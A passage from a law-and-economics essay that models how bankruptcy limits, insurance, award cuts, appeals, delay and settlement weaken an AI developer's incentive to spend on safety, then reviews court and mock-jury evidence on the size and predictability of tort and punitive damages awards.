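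Limited assets can also produce too much care overall. Victims cannot collect money that a company has already spent on safeguards, so if the company goes bankrupt, they have in effect paid for part of its precautions. Beard pointed this out in 1990. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that the effect can produce excessive care only in precautions that make accidents less likely. The effect is tiny in the running example. If the award is certain to be $200 million, a developer with $223 million in assets would spend $23.5 million instead of $23.0 million, and one with $150 million would still spend too little.

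A company can also put its assets out of reach, for example by transferring them to a holding company, as Shavell mentions. If the developer moved half of its $400 million this way, the average payment would fall to $105 million and spending on safeguards would fall to $16.6 million.

### Risk-averse managers and the costs of bankruptcy

Economists often treat companies as risk-neutral because shareholders who own many stocks don't much mind a loss at one company. Shavell cautions that a loss may be large compared with the company's assets, and that managers who dislike risk may have enough freedom to act on that dislike.

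A developer with $2 billion in assets can pay even the largest award. If its managers have logarithmic utility, they value a dollar twice as much when the company has half as much money. They would spend $23.5 million on safeguards if every award were $200 million, but $25.6 million with the three unpredictable awards, because a loss of $1,150 million would take more than half of the company's assets. The same spread of awards makes the $400 million developer less careful.

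Bankruptcy costs also encourage developers to take more care, provided they fall on the people who choose the safeguards. Legal fees in a bankruptcy usually don't, because they come out of what victims and other creditors would have received. But owners may lose things that no creditor can collect, such as a research team that leaves for a competitor. If bankruptcy would cost the owners of the $400 million developer another $100 million in this way, their average loss after an accident would rise from $125 million to $135 million, and spending on safeguards would rise from $18.3 million to $19.1 million. Managers may want to avoid bankruptcy even more than owners do, since they would lose their jobs.

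### What insurance does to the signal

Insurers made about 93.5 percent of US tort liability payments in 1990, according to figures that Shavell cites. So a company's incentive depends largely on its insurance policy.

If an insurer can see how careful a company is, it can lower the premium when the company takes more care. Shavell's example is a building owner with a 5 percent risk of being liable for $1 million after a fire. Fire extinguishers would reduce the risk to 1 percent, so an insurer that charges exactly its expected costs would lower the premium by $40,000 for an owner who installs them. The owner then has the right incentive to take care without bearing any risk. In the running example, a fully insured developer with such a policy would spend $23.0 million on safeguards, however widely awards varied.

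An insurer that can't see a company's precautions has to charge the same premium whether or not the company is careful, but it can encourage care by leaving part of the risk with the company. If the developer bore 40 percent of each award, its average payment would be $80 million and it would spend $13.9 million on precautions, compared with nothing if it were fully insured. Shavell expects companies to choose partial cover, because an insurer who expects carelessness charges too much for full cover. He argues that this insurance is still good for society, since it protects companies from risk while victims receive full compensation. This argument depends on companies being able to pay the part they keep.

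Insurance also costs more than the claims it pays. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, reports that administrative expenses take up 30 to 40 percent of premiums in most markets. He argues that the law should count these costs when determining how much care is worth taking, because a precaution that reduces harm also reduces the cost of insuring against it. This saving can also strengthen a company's own incentive to take care. If an insurer charged 30 percent more than expected claims and adjusted the premium for care, a fully insured developer would spend $25.6 million on safeguards, and lower insurance costs would offset part of the extra $2.6 million.

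Insurance would also help with limited assets, but the companies with the fewest assets have the least reason to buy it. If the premium equalled expected claims, full cover would cost the $400 million developer $200 million multiplied by the chance of an accident. Without insurance, it would expect to pay only $125 million multiplied by that chance, because victims would bear the rest. A risk-neutral developer would therefore buy full cover only if the law or its customers required it.

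Insurers may not want to sell this insurance either. Suppose that 1,000 users each have a 1 percent chance of a $1 million injury. The expected total harm is $10 million, but its standard deviation is about $3 million if the injuries are independent and about $100 million if a single flaw injures either everybody or nobody. Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, gives design defects as the typical case of harms that occur together, and manufacturing faults in single items as the opposite. A dangerous behaviour in a widely used AI model is closer to a design defect, because every user has the same model.

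Correlated losses are expensive to insure even when they are unlikely. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, compares two insurers that each sell $1 billion of coverage against a 1 percent risk. If the losses are independent car thefts, reserves of $12 million are almost certain to be enough. If all the losses come at once, the insurer needs the whole $1 billion in reserve. If holding reserves cost 4 percent a year, that insurer would have to collect $50 million in premiums, even though its expected claims are $10 million.

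Shavell uses this to explain why companies generally can't insure against changes in the law. Liability policies are a partial exception, because they usually cover awards under new rules as well as old ones. But the insurer can raise the premium or exclude the new risk when the policy is renewed, so a developer that expects courts to become stricter over the next decade can't pass all of that risk to an insurer today.

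### Cutting the largest awards

Judges who cut the largest awards make payments more predictable. If they reduce every $1,150 million award to $350 million and leave the rest unchanged, the standard deviation of awards falls from $320 million to $90 million. But the average award also falls, from $200 million to $120 million, so a risk-neutral developer that can pay any award spends $17.9 million on safeguards instead of $23.0 million.

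The change barely affects the $400 million developer. It could never have paid more than $400 million, so its average payment falls only from $125 million to $120 million, and its spending from $18.3 million to $17.9 million. Remittitur therefore weakens deterrence mostly for companies rich enough to pay large awards.

Whether this is a loss depends on the true harm. If an accident did $120 million of harm, the juries' average award of $200 million would be too high, and the cut would correct it exactly. A judge cannot easily tell from one case, because average payments have to be compared with average harm across all accidents, including those for which juries awarded too little and those that never led to a lawsuit. If only 60 percent of victims sued over that $120 million harm, awards averaging $200 million would already make the developer pay the right amount, an average of $120 million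 per accident, and any cut would make it pay too little.

*Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards* (Rasmusen, 1995) shows that a court which knows it makes mistakes should distrust unusually high or low measurements of harm and adjust them towards the typical figure. Suppose 80 percent of injuries of some kind cause $200 million of harm, 10 percent cause $150 million and 10 percent cause $250 million. The court's measurement is right 60 percent of the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to be $50 million too high or too low. If the court measures $250 million, the true figure is more often $200 million than $250 million, because $200 million injuries are so common. Its best estimate is about $214 million. For the same reason, it should raise a measurement of $150 million to about $186 million.

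These corrections leave the average at $200 million because the increases and reductions balance. If the court made only the reductions, the average would fall to $191 million. Federal courts have this problem because they allow remittitur but not additur. In the running example, where the cut is much deeper, judges would have to raise every $50 million award to $210 million to restore the $200 million average.

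Rasmusen also considers which victims choose to sue. If plaintiffs can predict that a court will overestimate their losses, more of them sue, which can justify lower awards. If they can't predict the court's mistakes, a plaintiff who sues over an injury that looks minor probably knows that it is worse than it looks, so the court should award somewhat more than its estimate of the loss. The right adjustment therefore depends on whether plaintiffs can predict the court's mistakes, and a rule that always reduces awards would sometimes lower awards that should be raised.

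In the running example the harm never varies, so an award of $1,150 million is always a mistake. But some very large awards follow very large harm, and cutting those directly removes deterrence. Shavell describes a careless company with a 10 percent chance of an accident. The accident usually causes harm of 100, but one time in five it causes harm of 500. Expected harm is 18, so a precaution that prevents the accident is worth buying at any price below 18. If courts limit payments to the usual 100, expected liability is only 10, and the company won't buy a precaution that costs 15.

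A court might object that the larger loss was too improbable for the company to owe full damages. Shavell answers that any accident is improbable if described in enough detail, such as which pickets of a fence a car broke. He makes an exception for accidents the company never imagined, because it couldn't have responded to that risk and limiting its liability therefore doesn't weaken its incentives. But this exception would give companies less reason to try to imagine possible accidents and more reason to claim in court that they hadn't imagined the one that occurred.

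Risk aversion is a better argument for moderate cuts to damages. Shavell and Franzoni both find that damages should be less than the harm when the company is risk-averse and has no insurance. For the $2 billion developer with cautious managers, cutting the top award from $1,150 million to about $860 million would reduce spending on safeguards from $25.6 million to $23.0 million. Cutting it to $350 million would reduce spending to $18.4 million, which is far too low.

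### Reversals on appeal

Suppose next that appeals courts cancel a fifth of the remaining awards for reasons unrelated to the developer's care, such as an error in the trial judge's instructions to the jury. These random reversals have the same effect on the developer as victims who never sue. The average payment falls from $120 million to $96 million, and spending on safeguards falls from $17.9 million to $15.7 million.

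Other reversals do not reduce safety. When a court cancels an award for an injury that the developer did not cause, the developer's legal costs fall, but spending another dollar on safeguards would save it as much as before.

Reversals can even strengthen the signal if careful companies win more of them. Suppose the reversal rate is still 20 percent for a developer that spends $15.7 million, but rises by two percentage points for each further million. The developer then spends $17.5 million, nearly as much as it would if appeal courts never reversed anything, and its reversal rate rises to about 24 percent. It spends more because doing so improves its odds in court, as in the models of an uncertain standard of care. A high reversal rate is therefore compatible with a strong safety signal, and the rate alone isn't enough to judge the effect of appeals.

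In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Shavell argues that appeals pick out wrong decisions cheaply because litigants often know when a court has made a mistake. If people appeal mainly when they can point to a mistake, the appeal court can correct many errors while hearing only some of the cases. He thinks this can be a better use of money than improving every trial.

Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, questioned the assumption in Shavell's model that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. If mostly wronged litigants appeal, the fact that somebody appealed is evidence of a mistake. Judges who reasoned this way would reverse more readily, which would encourage litigants without a good case to appeal as well. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals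 Process*, did not consider the criticism a problem for his analysis.

The size of the awards seems to me a more serious difficulty for AI cases.

A developer facing a $1,150 million award gains an expected $11.5 million from an appeal with only a 1 percent chance of success. If the appeal costs $3 million, the developer will appeal whether or not the trial court made a mistake. An appeal against a very large award is therefore weak evidence that the award was wrong, so the appeal judges have to determine that for themselves.

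Litigants may find it worthwhile to bring some appeals that are not worth the court's time to hear. Shavell (2010) compares the expected benefit of correcting a mistake with the cost of looking for it. If the chance of reversal is below a certain level, the court should not spend time on the case. If the chance is in a middle range, he favours discretionary review, in which judges first decide whether to take the appeal, because this saves the cost of a full hearing in some cases.

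The possibility of an appeal can also change awards that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006) points out that judges who want to avoid appeals will try to make decisions that nobody has a reason to challenge. A trial judge might cut a $1,150 million award because she expects the appeal court to reject it. The reversal rate could then be low even though the appeal court had a large influence on payments. Trial judges might instead take less care because they expect the appeal court to catch their mistakes.

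### Delay, interest and the whole sequence

A developer that can earn 10 percent a year on its money prefers to pay later. If it pays three years after the verdict and owes no interest, each dollar of the award costs it only 75 cents in today's money. The average payment of $96 million then costs the developer about $72 million, and it reduces its spending on safeguards to $12.8 million.

| Stage | Average payment ($ million) | Safeguards ($ million) | Chance of accident | Safeguards plus expected harm ($ million) |
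|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays every jury award in full | 200 | 23.0 | 5.0% | 33.0 |
| Developer has only $400 million | 125 | 18.3 | 8.0% | 34.3 |
| Judges cut the top award to $350 million | 120 | 17.9 | 8.3% | 34.6 |
| Appeal courts reverse a fifth at random | 96 | 15.7 | 10.4% | 36.5 |
| Developer pays three years later | 72 | 12.8 | 13.9% | 40.6 |

*Each row adds one change to the row above. The rule is strict liability, and the developer is risk-neutral and uninsured.*

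The chance of an accident nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, but the developer's expected liability is $10 million in every row because payments shrink in proportion. No one could tell from the developer's accounts that its incentive to invest in safety had weakened.

Interest on the award can undo the effect of delay. If the developer owes 4 percent a year while it appeals, the average payment is worth $81 million in today's money, and the developer spends $14.0 million on safeguards. At 10 percent, the delay has no effect. At 12 percent, appealing becomes expensive, and the developer spends $16.2 million, slightly more than it would if payment were immediate.

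A low interest rate on judgments also makes it profitable to file appeals that have no chance of success. Keeping $350 million for three years is worth about $54 million to a developer that earns 10 percent on the money and owes 4 percent interest on the judgment. Delay may further weaken the incentive to invest in safety if the developer could run out of money before the appeal ends.

These reductions affect spending differently under a negligence rule. Suppose the court sets a clear standard of care at $23.0 million. The developer can meet the standard and owe nothing, or ignore it and choose the care it would take under strict liability. Ignoring it costs 10 ln(A/20) in safeguards plus $10 million in expected liability, which exceeds $23.0 million as long as the average payment is above about $74 million. The developer therefore keeps spending $23.0 million in every row of the table except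 the last. At $72 million, being negligent becomes slightly cheaper, and spending drops at once to $12.8 million.

Spending declines more gradually when the standard is uncertain. With a standard deviation of $4 million in the standard and negligent developers paying full damages, spending falls from $24.9 million when the average payment is $200 million to $19.8 million when it is $96 million, and to about $13 million when it is $72 million. A clear standard of care can protect safety investment from considerable uncertainty about the size of the payment, but only while payments stay large enough to make negligence unprofitable.

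### Settling in anticipation

When the two sides settle, they bargain over the payment they would expect after a verdict, allowing for cuts, reversals and delay. Suppose they agree that the case is worth $72 million in today's money and a trial would cost each side $5 million. The developer will pay up to $77 million to avoid the trial, and the plaintiff will accept anything above $67 million. If they meet in the middle, the developer pays $72 million and takes the same care as it would if every case went to trial. Settling removes the spread of possible payments but preserves their average, which still depends on that spread and on the appeals.

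Plaintiffs often lack the money to wait for a trial or risk losing it. A woman with urgent medical bills, facing even odds of the smallest award and a one-in-five chance of losing everything on appeal, might settle for $47 million. The midpoint is then $62 million, and the developer's spending on safeguards falls from $12.8 million to $11.3 million. Unpredictable awards can therefore weaken the incentive to invest in safety even if the developer is risk-neutral. A developer with cautious managers would pay more to avoid a trial, which raises the settlement again, so the result depends on which side is more averse to the trial's risk.

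When awards vary widely, the two sides are also more likely to disagree about what a case is worth. Suppose the plaintiff expects $90 million, the developer expects $60 million, and a trial would cost each side $5 million in legal fees. She will refuse anything below $85 million and it will offer at most $65 million, so they go to trial. If all the developer's cases went to trial and the true average award was $72 million, an accident would cost it an average of $77 million, including legal fees. A developer that foresaw this would spend $13.5 million on safeguards, slightly more than if it had expected to settle.

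## Court records: how widely awards vary and how much of them is paid

Court records contain figures on how widely awards vary and how much of them defendants end up paying, neither of which the models specify. But the records rarely include any measure of how careful the defendant was, so they can't show how much a company would have saved by buying more safeguards.

### Compensation for injuries

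Some of the best records come from Texas, where insurers had to report their malpractice payments claim by claim. *Do Defendants Pay What Juries Award* (Hyman, Black and colleagues, 2007) uses these reports to study 306 jury verdicts for patients, in claims that closed between 1988 and 2003 with a payment of at least $25,000. The average award was $1.25 million, but the median (the middle award) was $319,000. A few very large verdicts pull up the average and cause much of its change from year to year. All the Texas figures are in 1988 dollars.

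Awards could vary widely even if juries treated similar injuries alike, because some patients are hurt much worse than others. The Texas reports don't record how bad each injury was, so the nearest substitute is economic damages, such as medical bills and lost pay. In 203 cases, juries awarded both economic damages and non-economic damages, such as those for pain. Economic damages explain about 30 percent of the variation in non-economic damages in those cases, measured on a logarithmic scale. Patients awarded ten times as much in economic damages typically received about 2.7 times as much in non-economic damages.

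The other 70 percent is a mixture of inconsistency and real differences between patients. For example, a retired woman in constant pain may have lost no pay. Researchers can't separate the two using court records, but they can with experiments that show many jurors the same case.

### Are punitive awards predictable?

*Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) analysed 11,610 trials that plaintiffs won in 1991–92, 1996 and 2001 in about 45 of the 75 most populous US counties. Trained coders collected the data directly from court clerks' offices for a survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics and the National Center for State Courts. Many other studies instead use commercial verdict reporters, which contain too many plaintiff wins and large awards.

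Juries and judges awarded punitive damages in fewer than 5 percent of these cases, and 60 percent of the punitive awards were below $100,000. For jury awards, the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.62, but the average was 2.90, with a standard deviation of 13.81. For awards by judges, the median was 0.66, the average 1.60 and the standard deviation 4.54.

Eisenberg and colleagues nevertheless consider punitive awards fairly predictable, because large ones usually accompany large compensatory awards. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the compensatory award explains half of the variation in punitive awards by juries and 81 percent of the variation in those by judges.

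Even with half of the variation explained, a company still faces a lot of uncertainty. For a case with $10 million in compensation, the equation for juries predicts a punitive award of about $2.5 million. Based on the spread of awards in the sample, about a third of real awards would fall below $0.5 million or above $14 million. These figures apply only to juries that have already decided to award punitive damages.

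In *Are Punitive Damages Really Insignificant, Predictable, and Rational?*, the economist Polinsky (1997) objected to *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, an earlier article with similar conclusions. He argued that its results would also fit a system in which juries award punitive damages at random. Suppose every jury ignored what the defendant did and set punitive damages by multiplying compensation by a random number between a tenth and ten. Because compensation ranges from hundreds of dollars to many millions, it would still explain around 70 percent of the variation in punitive awards, more than it does in the real data.

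This seems to me the most important objection for safety investment. A company that expects punitive damages of about 0.6 times compensation can budget for them. But apart from preventing accidents, extra care reduces those damages only if juries punish careless companies more than careful ones, and the survey did not measure defendants' conduct.

Polinsky also argued that punitive damages could influence litigation even if juries seldom award them. For example, a defendant might pay more to settle a case to avoid the risk. Researchers who studied six Georgia counties found that asking for punitive damages had no significant effect on whether a case settled. That result leaves open whether defendants paid more to settle.

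The legal scholars Hersch and Viscusi disagree with Eisenberg and colleagues mainly about the largest awards. According to Eisenberg and colleagues, Hersch and Viscusi accept that compensation and punitive damages are closely related in ordinary cases. For awards of at least $100 million, Viscusi found no significant relation between the two when they were measured in dollars, but a significant one when they were measured in logarithms. Both results can hold because logarithms reduce the weight of a few multibillion-dollar awards. Logarithms are suitable for predicting a typical award, but a company that wants to know whether a verdict could bankrupt it has to look at the dollar amounts.

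### Ratio limits and Exxon v. Baker

The US Supreme Court has tried, slowly, to make punitive damages more predictable by limiting their ratio to compensation (Del Rossi and Viscusi, 2009, *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*). In 1991 it accepted a ratio of four to one, and in 1993 it accepted one of 526 to one. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. In 2007 it added that a jury may consider harm to other people when judging how bad a company's conduct was, but may not increase the award to punish the company for that harm.

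*Exxon v. Baker* (2008) arose from the 1989 wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon had left the ship under a captain who had relapsed into drinking. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeals court cut to $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court then limited the punitive damages to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation. The case fell under maritime law, which federal judges largely make themselves, so the Court could set a stricter limit than the Constitution requires.

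The majority relied heavily on the 2006 survey results in its judgment, which FindLaw reproduces. It accepted that punitive damages were rare and usually modest, but thought the real problem was "the stark unpredictability of punitive awards", citing the average ratio of 2.90 and the standard deviation of 13.81. In its view, even a "bad man" who cares only about consequences should be able to see roughly what penalty he is risking.

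The Court doubted that better-worded jury instructions would help, because federal judges had given very different sentences for similar crimes until detailed guidelines limited their discretion. It rejected a fixed dollar limit because there is no standard injury to base one on, and chose instead to cap the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Because the median ratio was below one to one, the majority took one to one as a fair upper limit for conduct that was reckless but neither malicious nor driven by profit.

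Researchers on both sides of the predictability dispute criticised this reasoning. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, argue that using a median to set an upper limit has no sound scientific basis, because half of all awards are above the median by definition and some of those punish much worse conduct. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010), in *Variability in Punitive Damages*, say their own data don't support the Court's concern about unpredictability, and call the high and variable ratio an artifact.

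Arithmetic supports part of that reply. A jury that awards $1,000 in compensation and $50,000 in punitive damages produces a ratio of 50, although a large company could easily pay the total. In the 2006 equation for juries, the typical ratio falls from about 0.95 when compensation is $10,000 to 0.25 when it is $10 million. A standard deviation calculated across all cases therefore exaggerates the uncertainty about large ones. Some uncertainty remains, as the range from $0.5 million to $14 million shows.

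Three of the eight justices who took part would have upheld the $2.5 billion award. One of them, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, asked whether a greater risk should allow a higher ratio, since the captain's attempt to rock the ship off the reef could have spilled millions of gallons more. Her question points to a weakness in using ratio limits to encourage safety. They tie the punishment to the harm that happened, so if two companies take the same risk, the one that happens to cause less harm pays less.

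Exxon still had strong reasons to avoid another spill. It had spent $2.1 billion on cleanup and at least $1.3 billion on criminal penalties and settlements. With the jury's punitive award, the total would have been about $8.4 billion. With the Court's limit, it was about $3.9 billion, most of which was not punitive damages. The Court set that limit 19 years after the accident.

### Punitive awards of $100 million or more

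Del Rossi and Viscusi found 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million between 1985 and 2008, using verdict databases, court opinions and news reports. The average was $3.0 billion, but 73 percent were below $500 million. Five awards against cigarette companies made up about three-quarters of the total amount. One of them awarded a single smoker $28 billion, about 43,000 times her compensation. The appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy notes that 16 of the 100 awards were in the drug and health care industry and nine in the car industry.

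It is unclear what happened to most of this money. *The Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Viscusi, 2004) examined the first 64 awards and found that defendants appealed most of them, courts seldom reversed them, and many cases settled without an appeal. Such settlements are usually secret. According to Hyman and colleagues, Viscusi could find out what happened after the verdict in only ten cases, where the average reduction was 76 percent. Ten cases are too few for a reliable average, and cases with public outcomes may differ from those with secret ones.

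Del Rossi and Viscusi report that the number of blockbuster punitive damages awards, their total value and their ratio to compensatory damages all fell significantly after *State Farm*. *Taming Blockbuster Punitive Damages*, a later article by Viscusi and McMichael, also reports that their number fell over the previous decade.

Recent claims about very large verdicts come largely from groups with a stake in the answer. The Institute for Legal Reform (2023), part of the US Chamber of Commerce business lobby, says that punitive awards are larger than ever and that awards of eight or nine figures occur regularly. Its members would benefit from tighter limits. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group critical of the insurance industry, argues the other side in *The Myth of Nuclear Verdicts*. It points out that 74 percent of patients who win a jury verdict receive less than the jury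 awarded. The two groups could both be right, because the institute is counting verdicts rather than payments. Payments matter more for a company's incentives, and the institute itself acknowledges that courts often reduce the largest awards.

### What defendants pay after a verdict

The 306 Texas verdicts totaled $482 million with interest, and defendants paid $212 million, or 44 percent. Three-quarters of the patients received less than the jury had awarded them. The shortfall averaged 8 percent for verdicts under $100,000 and 56 percent for verdicts over $2.5 million. A patient awarded $1 million typically received $575,000, and one awarded $10 million received $3.4 million.

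As in the first section's invented example, the average reduction is a poor guide to the average payment. The average payment was $692,000, well below the $1.12 million that results from applying the average reduction of 29 percent to the average verdict with interest of $1.58 million.

Earlier researchers also found that juries award more than defendants pay, but the size of the gap varies a great deal.

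| Cases | Verdicts with known outcome | Reduction in total dollars | Average reduction per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civil cases, Illinois and California, 1982–84 | 456 | 29% | 7% for the smallest awards, 43% for the largest |
| US verdicts of $1 million or more, 1984–85 | 198 | 57% | 30% |
| Malpractice in New York, Florida and California, 1985–97 | 215 | – | 38%, 8% and 10% |
| Malpractice verdicts over $5 million, Pennsylvania, 1999–2001 | 22 | – | about 80% |
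| Malpractice, Texas, 1988–2003 | 306 | 56% | 29% |

*Figures as reported by Hyman and colleagues. Some of these studies cover court-ordered reductions rather than actual payments.*

The first row comes from *Posttrial Adjustments to Jury Awards* (Shanley and Peterson, 1987), a study for the research organisation RAND. Shanley and Peterson concluded that the system was already reducing excessive awards in much the way reformers wanted. But judges were responsible for only 23 percent of the reductions in the study. In 62 percent of cases with a reduction, the two sides settled for less after the verdict, and in another 13 percent the plaintiff had trouble collecting.

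Judges mattered even less in Texas, where they directly changed the result in 19 of the 306 cases. Those changes explain about 3 percent of the gap between verdicts and payments, and statutory caps explain about 30 percent. The main reason was insurance policy limits, which explain at least 73 percent of the gap in cases where a single defendant and a single insurer paid. One verdict came to $13.4 million with interest, and the patient settled for the doctor's policy limit of $181,000. Verdicts exceeded the policy limit in 77 cases, by a total of $97.9 million. Insurers paid $11.7 million of this excess, defendants paid $1.5 million themselves, and nobody paid the rest. Patients' lawyers told the researchers that they treated the policy limit as a ceiling and didn't usually look into a doctor's personal wealth.

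A large AI developer could not count on reductions of that size, since it could pay far more than a doctor. Without policy limits, the reduction in the single-payer cases would have been about 14 percent instead of 52 percent. The 14 percent is only a rough estimate, because caps and judges would then have removed some of the money that policy limits had already kept plaintiffs from collecting. Hospitals and nursing homes paid reduced amounts about as often as doctors did. Hyman and colleagues had expected them to pay a larger share and call the result a puzzle.

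Some defendants limit their risk before the jury decides through a high-low agreement, which sets a minimum and a maximum payment whatever the verdict. Under one such agreement, the defendant paid $6 million after a $111 million verdict. These agreements can also help plaintiffs who lose. In Texas, 43 patients received an average of $206,000 after a verdict for the defence, and local lawyers thought that many of these payments came from high-low agreements. Payments therefore vary less than verdicts. A Texas verdict ten times as large as another typically led to a payment only 5.7 times as large.

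### Reversals on appeal

Few trials lead to a decision by an appeal court. Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, followed 8,038 civil trials in 46 large counties and found 549 concluded appeals, about 7 percent. Plaintiffs and defendants appealed at similar rates, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Civil Trials on Appeal Part 1*. But Eisenberg and Heise (2015), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?*, describe a pattern in both federal and state courts in which defendants fare better than plaintiffs on appeal, and appeal courts overturn jury verdicts more often than judges' decisions.

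Defendants' greater success on appeal has at least two possible explanations. Appeal judges may suspect that juries favour injured people over companies. Or defendants may bring stronger appeals, because the two sides choose differently which cases to pursue. Either way, a company deciding how much to spend on safety can expect some relief on appeal. But if judges distrust juries, careful and careless companies may benefit alike, which would weaken the incentive to be careful.

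The Texas Lawbook reports that the law firm Haynes and Boone found Texas appeal courts reversed 34 percent of the jury verdicts they reviewed, up from 25 percent nine years earlier. If a third of the 549 appeals had succeeded, appeal courts would have overturned only about 2 percent of all the trials. But a company facing a very large award will nearly always appeal, so its chance of a reversal is closer to a third.

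Reversal rates also exclude cases that settle while an appeal is pending. Texas lawyers suggested to Hyman and colleagues that plaintiffs accepted larger reductions over time because appeals courts had become friendlier to defendants. A defendant can benefit from threatening to appeal even if no court reverses the judgment.

### Claims that never reach a verdict

Verdicts are a small and unusual part of what companies pay. Of 13,269 Texas malpractice claims with payments of at least $25,000, only 349, or 2.6 percent, went through a complete jury trial. The records leave out most of the patients who lost, and patients lose about three-quarters of malpractice trials nationally. They also usually leave out cases in which an appeals court cancelled the whole award, so they understate the role of judges.

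Cases that go to trial are unusual because the two sides usually settle when they agree on what a claim is worth. Suppose both sides can easily predict the outcome of 95 claims in 100, and the other five could go either way. The 95 settle and the five go to trial, where plaintiffs win about half. Someone who studied only the verdicts would conclude that outcomes are random, even though 95 of the 100 were predictable. Trial records therefore probably overstate how unpredictable liability is for an ordinary claim. They may be more representative of claims against AI developers, because the two sides have few earlier cases to help them agree on a value.

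Hyman and colleagues found that settlements in Texas did not tend to rise in the years after large verdicts. They think that insurers and experienced lawyers bargain over what a defendant would actually pay and ignore sums that nobody could collect. By the same reasoning, plaintiffs would demand more from a company that could pay a huge verdict in full.

### Figures for forecasting a company's exposure

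A company estimating its expected liability should start with records of paid claims, which include settlements, and use the average payment rather than the median. The median payment after a Texas verdict was $259,000, little more than a third of the average. The company should also leave out reductions that came from insurance policy limits, unless it is as unable to pay as the defendants in those cases were.

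The expected cost of punitive damages depends on how often juries award them and how large they are. In 1996 and 2001, juries awarded them in 2.2 percent of the bodily injury cases that plaintiffs won, and in 11.6 percent of the cases without bodily injury. Over all three survey periods, juries that awarded punitive damages gave about $2 in punitive damages for every dollar of compensation, more than three times the median ratio of 0.62. If the $2 figure held for bodily injury cases, and compensation in the cases with punitive awards were no larger than usual, punitive damages would add only about 4 cents to each dollar of compensation. Most of those 4 cents would come from a few very large awards, which courts are also most likely to cut.

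## Experiments with mock jurors and with people choosing how careful to be

Two juries in the same Alabama court, with the same judge, heard identical claims against the car maker BMW for repainting a car and selling it as new. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none, according to *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002). Researchers can find out how often juries would disagree like this by giving one invented case to many mock jurors, who are people eligible for real jury service.

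### Agreement about conduct, disagreement about dollars

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, recruited 899 registered voters in Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. Every participant read ten short cases in which an injured customer had already won $200,000 in compensation from a company. One group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 6, another rated how severely the company should be punished on the same scale, and a third set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers made 28 versions of the cases by varying the company's size and the severity of some injuries.

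Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the 28 versions almost identically by how much punishment the company deserved. To test whether juries would also agree, the researchers drew twelve answers at random for each version, treated the median as a jury's verdict, then repeated this with new juries. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.89 for punishment ratings but only 0.42 for dollar awards (a correlation of 1 would mean both rounds followed exactly the same pattern). The first round's awards would therefore explain only about 18 percent of the variation in the second's.

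| Case, named after the plaintiff | Average punishment rating (0–6) | Median punitive award | Range for 95% of simulated juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 5.1 | $2,000,000 | $500,000 to $15,000,000 |
| Frank | 4.8 | $1,000,000 | $225,000 to $4,000,000 |
| Susan | 3.3 | $300,000 | $100,000 to $1,000,000 |
| Carl | 2.6 | $200,000 | $50,000 to $750,000 |
| Jack | 1.2 | $0 | $0 to $350,000 |
| Sarah | 0.5 | $0 | $0 to $1,000 |

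*Results from Sunstein and colleagues for large companies. Joan's and Jack's cases are the versions with the more serious injury.*

Sunstein and colleagues blame the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no reference point. Psychologists who ask people to rate the loudness of a sound with a number usually play a reference sound first and give it a number, called a modulus. Without a modulus, one listener may rate a sound 200 and a louder one 500, while another rates the same two sounds 10 and 25. The listeners agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers are far apart. Jurors have the same difficulty because nobody tells them what dollar amount corresponds to a severe punishment.

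This kind of disagreement need not weaken a company's incentive to be careful. Suppose that half of juries award $1 million for reckless conduct and $250,000 for a lesser lapse, while the other half award four times as much for each. The average award is $2.5 million for recklessness and $625,000 for the lapse, so a company that commits the lapse instead of acting recklessly saves an average of $1.875 million per case, the same as if every jury awarded the average. Sunstein and colleagues accept this reasoning, but they expect companies to waste money estimating the average and risk-averse managers to become too cautious.

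The experiment also provides evidence on whether juries punish worse conduct more, which court records left open. The median award in the table rises from nothing to $2 million as the punishment rating rises, so these mock jurors were not choosing sums at random, unlike in Polinsky's hypothetical. The evidence is indirect because the cases differed in more than how careful the company had been.

Company size and the severity of the injury also changed the awards, but not how outrageous participants found the conduct. For the same acts, the average award was about $1,010,000 against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones. In the cases with two versions of the injury, the average was $1,171,000 for the more serious version and $728,000 for the other. The effect of size strengthens a large company's incentive to behave better, since it roughly doubles what the company saves in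 punitive damages by doing so.

Exxon paid for the study while it was contesting the $5 billion verdict over the Exxon Valdez, although Sunstein and colleagues state that the company had no responsibility for their conclusions. Participants read brief summaries and heard no lawyers. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* points out that leaving out cross-examination can make a mock trial a poorer guide to real ones. Hearing arguments from both sides might increase or reduce agreement among jurors.

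### Deliberation and lawyers' demands

The 1997 study assumed that discussion would leave a jury near the middle of its members' views. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, later studied juries that did deliberate and found that discussion raised dollar awards and made them less predictable. They attribute the increase to what they call a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade jurors more than arguments for a lower one. A company that estimated its exposure by surveying individual jurors would therefore tend to underestimate it.

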